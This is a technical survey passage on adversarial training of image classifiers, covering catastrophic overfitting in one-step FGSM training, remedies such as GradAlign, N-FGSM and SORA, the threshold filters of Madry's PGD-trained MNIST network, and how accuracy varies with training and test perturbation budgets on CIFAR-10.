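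If ‖g‖₁ is 0.5 per grey level and pᵀHp is −0.125, the loss peaks 4 grey levels along the line. It has risen by 1 there, enough to cut the probability of the correct class from 60% to 22%. At 8 grey levels the loss is back to its starting value, so FGSM with ε = 8 does no damage. The slope at that point is −0.5, the opposite of the slope at the clean image. An iterated attack with steps of 2 stops at the peak and succeeds. If pᵀHp is −0.15 instead, the loss at 8 grey levels is 0.8 lower than at the start, making the attacked image easier to classify than the clean one, which is how accuracy on FGSM can exceed clean accuracy.

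From then on, the attack produces training images that reveal little about the network's weaknesses. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on these images distorts the loss even more, and that most one-step methods cannot recover. Its tests at several budgets also show the bend directly. The table compares two CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255, one on FGSM and one on ten-step PGD.

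| Trained on | Tested on | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 38.2% | 91.3% | 58.1% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| FGSM | PGD | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | FGSM | 70.9% | 64.1% | 50.9% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| PGD | PGD | 70.5% | 63.1% | 45.9% | 30.3% | 17.0% |

The FGSM-trained network is far more accurate against FGSM at 5/255 than at 3/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a budget of 5/255 allows every change that 3/255 allows. FGSM moves an image along the same line whatever the budget, so for at least 53% of the test images the network must be wrong 3 grey levels along that line and right again at 5. An attacker with the larger budget could stop at 3. The FGSM score therefore measures accuracy at only one point on the line, and the PGD scores show that the network has almost no robustness to other changes within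 the budget.

Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting, and it fits Kurakin and colleagues' remark that training with a fixed ε gave robustness only at that value. But the peak in accuracy matches the training budget only loosely. This network was trained at 8/255, yet its accuracy was much higher at 5/255 than at 9/255. Training with larger budgets moved the peak to larger ε. The scores of collapsed networks also vary widely between runs. At 8/255, FGSM accuracy had a standard deviation of 13 points for this architecture and 19 for another.

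A network with a single convolutional layer of four filters also collapsed when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained it at ε = 10/255. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified faint noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

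Teymourian and colleagues measured how much the loss surface bends along an attack step with PertAlign, the cosine between the gradients at the step's start and end. In one FGSM training run, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, slightly before the accuracies on FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. Training already computes almost everything needed for both gradients, so using PertAlign as a warning adds almost no computation.

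### Random starts

One-step training is attractive because FGSM needs only two gradient computations for each weight update, while seven-step PGD needs eight. Wong and colleagues found that starting the single step from a random point in the box keeps most of the benefit of PGD training. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD from ten random starts. The third column is the typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel value during training, calculated from a formula that Andriushchenko and Flammarion later derived.

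| Start | Step size | Typical change, in grey levels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the image | 8/255 | 8.0 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random | 8/255 | 6.5 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 7.1 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 8.0 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.7%.

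Because PGD can miss adversarial examples, Wong and colleagues also checked small MNIST networks by exact verification, which proves for each image whether any change within the budget could cause a misclassification. They trained the networks at a budget of 0.3 but verified them at 0.1, since exact verification at 0.3 would have taken too long. Verified accuracy was 96.8% after one-step training with a random start and 96.7% after PGD training. One-step training can therefore give real robustness, at least for small networks on an easy data set.

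Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought that training needs examples from the whole box, while plain FGSM supplies only corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every perturbation found by ten-step PGD to a corner before training on it. The network reached 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so training does not need examples from the interior of the box.

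They proposed instead that the random start works by making the perturbation shorter. If the step has size α, the average squared length of the perturbation is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 = d\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\right)$$

where d is the number of pixel values. A random start with a step of 10/255 gives a typical change of about 7 grey levels, since clipping often cuts the step short. With a step of 16/255, every pixel value ends at the edge of the box and the advantage disappears, as it did in Wong and colleagues' experiment. A shorter perturbation helps because the straight-line rise in the loss grows with α but the bend grows with α². Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.4%, against 45.6% with the random start. Both runs stopped early if a collapse began.

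*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a different account, in which the random start helps the network recover from a collapse. The paper reports an experiment that used plain FGSM, with a few batches of PGD training whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust, whereas training with only a random start failed permanently after about 15,000 batches. Both accounts can be true, because shorter steps could make collapses rarer and random starting points could make some of them reversible.

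A random start gives FGSM training only limited protection against collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training worked on CIFAR-10 up to 6/255, and FGSM training with a random start worked up to 9/255. At 10/255, the random-start network scored 0% on PGD. Stopping before the collapse recovers only part of the robustness of PGD training, giving 22.2% at 16/255 compared with 30.7%. Longer training also risks collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

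The result also depends on the architecture. When Teymourian and colleagues repeated the random-start method at 8/255, one version of ResNet-18 scored 42.5% on AutoAttack with little variation between runs. A slightly different version averaged 14.2% with a standard deviation of 20.0 points, which would result if one run in three reached about 42% and the other two fell to zero. A wider network scored 0% every time. A budget that is safe for one network may not be safe for another, and a single successful run is weak evidence that a method is stable.

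### Aligned gradients and larger noise

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, puts the bend into the training objective. It adds a penalty that grows as the gradients at the image and at a random nearby point x + η move apart:

$$L(\theta, x + \delta_{\text{FGSM}}, y) + \lambda\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big)$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss then has to stay nearly straight inside the box, and FGSM remains close to the best attack. With this penalty, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at any budget up to 16/255, nor at 24/255 or 32/255. It also survived 200 epochs. The cost is about three times the training time, because the program has to differentiate through a gradient.

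On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so there was no collapse for GradAlign to prevent. At 6/255, FGSM training with a random start collapsed after three epochs but plain FGSM training did not, the reverse of the order on CIFAR-10. The reversal may be due to chance, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not repeat these runs with many random seeds.

Two groups then found that more noise could replace the penalty. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022), Niu, Zhang and colleagues first simplified GradAlign by aligning the network's outputs instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and worked better. They then dropped the alignment and kept only the noise, which they added to the image. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues made a similar change in *Make Some Noise* (2022). Their method, N-FGSM, adds random noise of up to 2ε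 to each pixel value, takes an FGSM step of size ε from there, and does not clip the result back into the box.

N-FGSM is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on shorter perturbations, as Teymourian and colleagues point out. At ε = 8, it typically changes a pixel value by about 12 grey levels, more than plain FGSM training does, and can change it by up to 24. Yet in their CIFAR-10 tests, N-FGSM reached 48.7% on ten-step PGD at 8/255, 37.5% at 12/255 and 29.2% at 16/255, with the same nominal budget for training and testing each time. They attribute this to the varying distance and direction of the change, which keep the network from fitting its loss to one landing point. That explanation is hard to square with the success of training on corners alone, unless iteration itself provides enough variety. N-FGSM's training images also lie partly outside the box used for testing, so some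 of its robustness may come from training on larger changes.

### Choosing the step from the bend

SORA, Teymourian and colleagues' own method, measures the bend during training and adjusts the step to it. If g is the gradient where the step begins and g′ the gradient where it ends, the quadratic approximation gives the best step size as

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - p^{T}g'/\lVert g\rVert_1}$$

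In the earlier example, a step of 8 grey levels changes the slope from 0.5 to −0.5. The ratio in the denominator is then −1, so the formula gives 8/2 = 4, which is the true peak. If the slope does not fall, there is no peak and SORA uses the largest step it allows.

In practice, SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant (0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale), averages the ratio over recent batches, and limits the step size to 2ε. It then draws a separate random step size for each pixel value, between zero and the resulting α*. The estimate comes from earlier batches, so the method needs no extra passes through the network.

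The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 in tests by Teymourian and colleagues, all on the same architecture. PathMNIST is a set of small microscope images of colon tissue in nine classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| FGSM with a random start | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| GradAlign | 42.5% | 0.8% |
| N-FGSM | 44.0% | 1.9% |
| SORA | 43.8% | 35.5% |
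| Two-step PGD | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| Ten-step PGD | 46.2% | 50.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the one-step remedies are within two points of each other. SORA's measurement of the bend hardly matters there, because after a few early batches it almost always uses its largest allowed step. On PathMNIST, the step keeps changing, and the other one-step methods in the table collapse. Most of SORA's benefit on this data set comes from choosing the right step size. Removing the adaptive step cut its accuracy on ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random draw for each pixel value left it at 45.4%.

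The comparison on PathMNIST somewhat favours SORA because Teymourian and colleagues used that dataset to set two of SORA's three parameters, but ran the other methods with the settings their inventors recommended. Across the parameter combinations they tried, SORA's accuracy against ten-step PGD on PathMNIST ranged from 19.9% to 46.9%. They also searched for better settings for the competitors. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its PGD accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.8% to 37.1%, but the same setting lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. GradAlign never exceeded 9% on PathMNIST.

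SORA's lead is smaller on data not used to set its parameters. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA scored 18.6% against AutoAttack and N-FGSM scored 15.5%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of smaller images, N-FGSM led 16.6% to 14.3% on a wide network.

Training with a second attack step is still a serious alternative. Two-step PGD training needs three forward and three backward passes per batch, compared with two of each for SORA, but it was five points more accurate on PathMNIST. It can also suffer catastrophic overfitting. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, this happened at larger budgets than with plain FGSM, and adding GradAlign prevented it at 16/255.

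## The MNIST network trained for a budget of 0.3

Training on PGD avoids the collapse that FGSM training can cause, but it leaves open how a model behaves outside its training budget. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, shows this behaviour unusually clearly because people can read much of its defence directly from its weights. It has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a hidden layer of 1,024 units.

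After ordinary training, this architecture correctly classified 99.2% of clean digits but only 6.4% of digits perturbed by FGSM at ε = 0.3. The table gives the results after PGD training.

| Attack at ε = 0.3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, worst of 20 random starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, worst of 20 random starts | 89.3% |

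These figures have held up well. In *mnist challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited outsiders to attack a network trained in the same way. Its weights were secret at first and public from October 2017. Their own best attack on the public weights, 100-step PGD with 50 random starts, reduced accuracy to 89.6%. When the contest closed in May 2022, the leading attack had reduced it to 88.0%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left accuracy a quarter of a percentage point higher than the leading attack did, so gradient masking does not explain the network's resistance to ℓ∞ changes of 0.3.

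The network is at least as accurate at smaller budgets as at 0.3, but its accuracy drops sharply just past 0.3. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) report that an MNIST network trained at 0.3 had 91% accuracy at ε = 0.3 and 15% at ε = 0.4. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 decline more smoothly, so the sharp drop on MNIST needs its own explanation.

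### Three filters that act as thresholds

A convolutional filter computes a weighted sum over a small patch of pixels, adds a constant and passes the result through a ReLU, then repeats this across the image. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the first layer, they found that the robust network used only 3 of its 32 filters. In each of the three, only one weight differed from zero, so the filter responds to a single pixel x:

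$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$$

The output stays at 0 until x exceeds β/α, and an attack of size ε therefore has no effect on it if the pixel starts below β/α − ε. (Mądry and colleagues give this limit as β − ε, which is correct when α = 1.)

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, worked out the approximate values for the contest network. Of its 32 filters, 29 have very small weights. Two of the other three switch on at a pixel value of 0.3, with slopes α of 0.6 and 1.34, and the third switches on at 0.7, with a slope of 0.86. MNIST stores ink as white, mostly at or near 1, and background as black, at or near 0. An attack with a budget of 0.3 can therefore raise a black pixel to about 0.3, the threshold of the first two filters, or lower a white pixel to about 0.7, the threshold of the third.

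The next table follows one background pixel and one ink pixel through the steepest filter, which computes ReLU(1.34(x − 0.3)).

| Attack size ε | Background pixel raised to | Filter output | Ink pixel lowered to | Filter output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

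At perturbation sizes of 0.2 and 0.3, attacking the background pixel has no effect. The attacker can weaken an ink pixel, but at 0.3 it still produces 57% of its normal output.

At ε = 0.4, a background pixel produces 0.13, a seventh of the output of clean ink. But most of an MNIST image is background. In an image with 600 black pixels and 100 white ones, the background produces nothing at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.4, it can produce up to 80 in total, while the weakened ink produces only 40. The later layers were trained on images whose background produced nothing, and they can now receive more signal from the background than from the ink. Mądry and colleagues also suspect that the cause is thresholds tuned to the exact training budget.

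The training objective favours a threshold of 0.3 over 0.4. With the threshold at 0.4, an ink pixel attacked at 0.3 would keep only 50% of its output instead of 57%, and the background output would be no lower. The higher threshold would help only against attacks larger than 0.3, which the network never faces in training.

Thresholds are not a complete defence. Mądry and colleagues found that the second layer's weights had also become sparser and spread over a wider range, and that the output layer had developed strong biases for and against particular digits. When they built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. One possible reason is that the thresholds protect only the background, while the ink signal that reaches the later layers can still lose 43% of its strength.

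Other work still suggests that thresholding accounts for much of the robustness. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that MNIST networks with a fixed thresholding layer needed far fewer training images to become robust on new digits. The layer added no capacity, since the original networks could have learned the same filters. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* reports that the PGD-trained network did not do much better than rounding every pixel to black or white.

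### Why ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks get through

An ℓ∞ attack of 0.3 cannot lift a black pixel over the threshold, but an attack bounded in another norm can. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network of the same design on ℓ∞ PGD at 0.3 and attacked it with an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 10. Both budgets are much smaller than the norms of a 0.3 change to every pixel, which are 8.4 in ℓ2 and 235 in ℓ1. An ℓ2 budget of 2 is still enough to raise 11 background pixels to 0.6, and the strongest filter then gives each of them 43% of the output it gives clean ink. Spreading the same budget over 600 background pixels raises each only to 0.08, and the filter gives no output.

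The attacker therefore has to change a few pixels a lot, and the gradient doesn't show which ones. The slope of ReLU(1.34(x − 0.3)) is 0 when x is below 0.3 and 1.34 when x is above it. At a black pixel, the only gradient comes through the very weak filters, and it carries almost no information about what would happen if the pixel crossed the threshold. When Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around two test images, it rose in steep steps. Gradient-free attacks had found adversarial examples at right angles to the direction PGD took.

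One such attack is the Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which needs only the model's output label. It starts from a heavily distorted image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave it misclassified. The paper also tested the attack against defensive distillation, an early defence that relied on gradient masking. On MNIST, the perturbations needed to fool the distilled network were only about 17% larger, by the paper's measure, than those for an ordinary network.

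Tramèr and Boneh used the Boundary Attack for ℓ2 and the Pointwise Attack for ℓ1. The Pointwise Attack starts from a noisy, misclassified image and restores pixels to their original values as long as the label stays wrong. The gradient attacks in the table are PGD for ℓ2 and SLIDE for ℓ1. SLIDE is their own variant of PGD that changes only the pixels with the largest gradients at each step. They tested every network on 1,000 digits. In the combined rows, a digit is counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack they ran in that norm, including some not in the table.

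| Attack | No adversarial training | Trained on ℓ∞ | Trained on ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, PGD | 11.0% | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| ℓ2, Boundary Attack | 31.0% | 14.0% | 81.7% |
| ℓ2, all attacks combined | 8.5% | 11.3% | 71.8% |
| ℓ1, SLIDE | 13.0% | 66.9% | 70.4% |
| ℓ1, Pointwise Attack | 72.1% | 15.0% | 89.7% |
| ℓ1, all attacks combined | 12.4% | 12.1% | 68.0% |

Training on ℓ∞ attacks gives the network almost no ℓ2 robustness. Its true accuracy under ℓ2 attack is at most 11.3%, against 8.5% for the undefended network. An evaluator who used only PGD would wrongly conclude that ℓ∞ training gives better ℓ2 robustness than ℓ2 training. On the other two networks, the gradient attacks are the stronger ones, as usual. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports the same pattern in its own MNIST tests. Among the networks trained on a single perturbation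 type, only the ℓ∞-trained one resisted gradient attacks well but did poorly against attacks that use only the label. The paper also warns against judging a network by counting such filters, since a network with more of them can still do better against these attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh's account also explains why ℓ∞ attacks work well. Within the ℓ∞ box, a black pixel stays at or below 0.3 and a white one stays at or above 0.7, so hardly any of the strong filters switch on or off. The loss there is fairly flat but smooth enough for PGD to follow. An earlier, simpler explanation was that PGD training makes all gradients small, but Tramèr and Boneh object that this would hinder ℓ∞ attacks too.

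It is surprising that the ℓ2-trained network did not learn thresholds, because they would have made PGD fail more often and lowered the training loss. Training instead found a solution with a higher loss that gave real robustness. This was partly luck, because networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together did learn to mask their gradients. Training on a strong iterated attack therefore does not guarantee that a network will avoid masking.

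Mądry and colleagues originally thought their network resisted ℓ2 attacks. The 2017 version of their paper reports that it kept quite good accuracy against ℓ2 PGD even at ε = 4.5. That budget is enough to turn 20 black pixels completely white, and they noted that changes this large could confuse even a person. In hindsight, this accuracy was a warning sign, because a classifier should not be able to recognize digits that people can no longer read.

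Mądry and colleagues withdrew the claim in a later revision. They wrote that PGD greatly overestimates the network's ℓ2 robustness, probably because the thresholds mask the gradient, and added a test with the Boundary Attack in which the network is much more brittle. They still maintained that the network resists ℓ2 attacks better than an undefended one, but its advantage at a budget of 2 is less than three points in Tramèr and Boneh's results. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* found the PGD-trained network less robust than undefended ones to attacks limited only by the number of pixels they change.

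Some researchers described this as overfitting to the ℓ∞ norm. Tramèr and Boneh think that is a little unfair, because the training was only meant to resist ℓ∞ attacks.

### Attacks from outside the contest rules

The contest limited every pixel change to 0.3, but Sharma and Chen (2017) dropped that limit in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*. They built adversarial examples against three undefended networks of the same design and then tried them on the defended one. This transfer attack also gets around the missing gradients, because the undefended networks don't have the thresholds that cause them.

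Their main attack, EAD, looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

$$c\, f(x+\delta) + \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$$

while keeping all pixels between 0 and 1. The term f falls as the score of a wrong class rises above that of the correct one, and stops falling when the lead reaches a chosen value κ. A larger κ requires larger changes, but the examples are then more likely to fool other networks too. The constant c sets how much weight fooling the network gets compared with keeping the change small, and the ℓ1 term, weighted by λ, concentrates the change on fewer pixels. The table gives results for 1,000 digits, where any wrong label counts as a success and the sizes are averages over successful attacks.

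| Attack | Success rate | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 58 | 5.8 | 1.00 |
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 271 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

These results don't contradict the contest results, since the largest pixel changes are far above 0.3. Sharma and Chen were arguing instead that the ℓ∞ norm is a poor measure of visibility. EAD with κ = 10 and PGD with ε = 0.8 have the same average ℓ∞ size, but the PGD noise covers the whole image while the EAD changes are much harder to see. Their claim that EAD causes minimal visual distortion is more doubtful at the higher success rates. Mądry and colleagues judged that some of their own perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 4 would make people misread the digits, and EAD needs an ℓ2 norm of about 4 to succeed 94.5% of the time.

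### Training at larger budgets

Sharma and Chen found that training at a larger budget did not remove the sharp drop in accuracy at 0.3. They trained ten networks, at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, and tested each at its own training budget. Robust accuracy was 95.5% at 0.1, 92.7% at 0.2 and 91.1% at 0.3. At 0.4 it fell to 11.35%, and the network's accuracy on clean images was also 11.35%. The larger budgets gave 11.35% too, except 0.7, which gave 10.28%.

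The networks that scored 11.35% and 10.28% gave every image the same label. Of the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set, 1,135 are 1s and 1,028 are 7s, so these are the scores for labeling every image as a 1 or as a 7. No attack can lower them, because the label does not depend on the image. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same outcome in networks that were too small, but these were full-sized.

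Sharma and Chen concluded that PGD training cannot succeed on this network above 0.3, which they thought understandable because such large changes are plainly visible. Shaeiri and colleagues showed that the obstacle at 0.4 was where training started. They also found that training from random weights failed above about 0.35, and that changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate or PGD settings did not help. But training worked when they took a network already trained at 0.3 and trained it for five more epochs at 0.4, and also when they started at a budget of 0 and raised it by 0.01 each epoch. The table shows the results of both methods for 200-step PGD.

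| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 0.3 only | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| At 0.3, then at 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Budget raised gradually from 0 to 0.4 | 98% | 95% | 91% |

Starting from a network with ordinary training did not help, so the benefit came from robustness at a smaller budget. Shaeiri and colleagues computed the training loss at 200 points along the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. When the initial weights were random, the loss curve was bowl-shaped at small budgets but lost that shape as the budget grew, so gradient descent no longer had a reliable downhill path. When the initial weights came from training at 0.3, the curve was close to a bowl again. The threshold filters suggest a more concrete reason, though Shaeiri and colleagues did not test it. A network with thresholds at 0.3 only has to raise them a little. A network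 with random weights has no thresholds yet, and it can easily stop the attack from doing damage by giving every image the same label.

The robustness at 0.4 appears to be real. Shaeiri and colleagues attacked the network with 1,000 smaller PGD steps, PGD that followed the raw gradient instead of its sign, and gradient-free and transfer attacks, and none of these changed the result. They also report better ℓ2 robustness: at an ℓ2 budget of 5, the network had about 60% accuracy, compared with 30% for the network trained at 0.3. That comparison is much weaker evidence because it relies on PGD. If the new network has higher thresholds, they could produce the same improvement by masking the gradient more thoroughly.

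### The grey image at 0.5

Shaeiri and colleagues used the same method to train a network with a budget of 0.5, and it seemed to reach 80% robust accuracy. This figure has to be wrong, because every pixel value is within 0.5 of the midpoint and the grey-image attack mentioned earlier can therefore turn all the digits into the same image. The classifier must give that image a single label, which is correct for only one of the ten digits, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common digit, 11.35%. The last row of the filter table shows the same limit for a single pixel, where background and ink produce identical outputs.

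Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. The argument also implies that, among Sharma and Chen's collapsed networks, only the collapse at 0.4 was a failure of training, because at 0.5 and above no classifier can do better on this test set than labelling every image as a 1.

Shaeiri and colleagues knew that an accuracy of 80% was impossible, so they looked for the adversarial examples that PGD had missed. PGD with 1,000 smaller steps lowered accuracy to 30%. Taking 2,000 very large steps along the raw gradient lowered it to between 14% and 20%. That is still above the limit, so even this attack missed some adversarial examples. They concluded that the network had overfitted to the coarse PGD used in training, much as other networks overfit to FGSM. When they repeated the training with 200 steps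 of 0.005, the final training loss rose from 0.6 to 1.2, and accuracy under that same attack was 30%.

At budgets just below 0.5, an attack cannot reach the grey image, and a classifier of purely black and white pictures can still be robust. It can round each pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1, which undoes any change smaller than 0.5. Shaeiri and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple model with two classes, in which each pixel randomly takes one of two values and each class has its own pattern of more likely values. The best robust classifier rounds the pixels and picks the class whose pattern is closer. Its error rate stays the same until the budget reaches half the distance between the two values, where it jumps to 50%.

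Real digits have some grey pixels along the edges of the strokes, and a smaller attack can push those across the midpoint. But 90% accuracy at 0.4 shows that the sharp drop in accuracy just past 0.3 comes from the training budget, not the digits. The same shortcut doesn't work on colour photographs, because their pixel values are spread over the whole range and no single threshold separates an object from its background.

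## CIFAR-10 networks trained at one budget and tested at others

A CIFAR-10 network has no thresholds like those of the MNIST network, so there is no obvious ε at which its robustness should end. Kurakin and colleagues advised drawing ε at random for each training image, because networks trained with a fixed ε were robust only at that value. They got their best ImageNet results by drawing ε from the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 grey levels, cut off at 16. About 72% of these values are below 8, and their average is 5.8.

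But they trained on one-step attacks, which can teach a network to resist only one step length. PGD can end at any point within the perturbation budget, so a network trained on it should also resist attacks with smaller budgets, and in experiments it does.

### A grid of training and test budgets

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a separate network at each of five budgets and tested every network at all five. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. A training budget of 0 means ordinary training, and a test budget of 0 means clean images.

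| Training budget | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Hou and Liu describe this pattern as diagonal dominance, because the best network at each test budget is nearly always the one trained at that budget. The exception is 4/255, where the network trained at 8/255 does just as well.

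Accuracy falls steeply above the training budget, but without the sudden drop seen on MNIST. The network trained at 4/255 scores 65.5%, 58.2%, 50.6%, 43.3% and 36.6% at test budgets of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 grey levels. It loses about 7 points per grey level, while the network trained at 8/255 loses nearly 6 over the same range, even though all these attacks are within its training budget.

The main disadvantage of training at a larger budget than the test budget is lower clean accuracy. At a test budget of 1/255, the network trained at 8/255 is 6.5 points less accurate than the one trained at 1/255, but on clean images the gap is 9 points. Under attack, it still correctly classifies 95% of the images it gets right when clean, compared with 93% for the other network. At a test budget of 4/255, the figures are 78% for the network trained at 8/255, 74% for the one trained at 4/255 and 55% for the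 one trained at 1/255. Training at a larger budget therefore makes correct classifications more stable at every smaller budget too.

If attackers alter fewer than about 29% of the images, the network trained at 1/255 makes fewer mistakes overall than the one trained at 8/255, even when every attack uses the full 8/255 budget.

AutoAttack finds more errors, especially in networks trained at small budgets. At a test budget of 8/255, it lowers accuracy from 20.5% to 7.1% for the network trained at 1/255, and from 43.1% to 31.3% for the one trained at 8/255. It also weakens the diagonal pattern. When Hou and Liu repeated the experiment with wider networks, the one trained at 4/255 scored highest under AutoAttack at 2/255, with 79.1%, compared with 77.5% for the one trained at 2/255.

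The pattern in this grid is more reliable than the absolute numbers, which are low for this kind of training. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) also trained a ResNet-18 on PGD at 8/255, and it scored 48.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 31.3% in this grid. One likely reason is robust overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. Hou and Liu trained for 200 epochs, whereas Addepalli's group kept the version of each standard network that did best on separate validation images.

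### Random budgets

Hou and Liu also tested a version of the 2016 advice by drawing ε uniformly at random during PGD training. The resulting network scored 87.6% on clean images, 83.8% at 1/255, 78.6% at 2/255, 67.0% at 4/255 and 39.2% at 8/255. Compared with the network trained only at 8/255, it scored 3.5 points higher on clean images and 3.9 points lower at 8/255.

Training with random budgets gives a similar result to training with a fixed budget of 4/255. The random-budget network scored 2.6 points higher at 8/255 and 1.5 higher at 4/255, but 0.9 lower on clean images. Averaged over the five test budgets, it scored 71.2% and the 4/255 network 70.6%. Random budgets can stop a network from fitting one particular step length, but PGD training has already mostly removed that problem.

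Combining the specialised networks did not help either. The ensemble had five times as many parameters and was 94.5% accurate on clean images, but only 20.1% accurate at 8/255, about the same as the network trained at 1/255.

### A separate budget for each image

A fixed or random ε ignores differences between images, some of which are much closer to another class than others. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, analysed this using each image's margin, by which they mean the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label. (For the linear classifier, this was the breaking point.)

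They proved that if the training ε equals an image's margin (the smallest perturbation that changes its predicted label), reducing the worst loss within ε increases the margin or leaves it unchanged. Training with a smaller ε raises a lower bound on the margin, but training with a larger ε raises only an upper bound, so the margin itself can shrink. For example, if an image has a margin of 3 grey levels and the training budget is 8, an update could lower the worst loss within 8 levels and still shrink the margin to 2.

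This seems to happen in practice. Ding and colleagues measured the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images for a network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5. At the end of training, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05, while some were well above 2.5.

Their alternative, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, runs PGD on each correctly classified image and then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the predicted label changes. Training on that point pushes the decision boundary away from the image until the margin reaches a chosen limit. MMA trains on misclassified images without attacking them. In the ℓ2 experiment, it reduced the share of margins below 0.05 to 20.4%.

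The next table gives their results for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, with all budgets in grey levels. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under each of ten randomly started PGD attacks and all the attacks made against 31 other networks. TRADES is a widely used variant of adversarial training with a fixed budget. It trains for clean accuracy and separately penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

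| Training | Clean | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, fixed at 8 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 26.6% | 12.3% |
| PGD, fixed at 16 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 33.6% | 22.7% |
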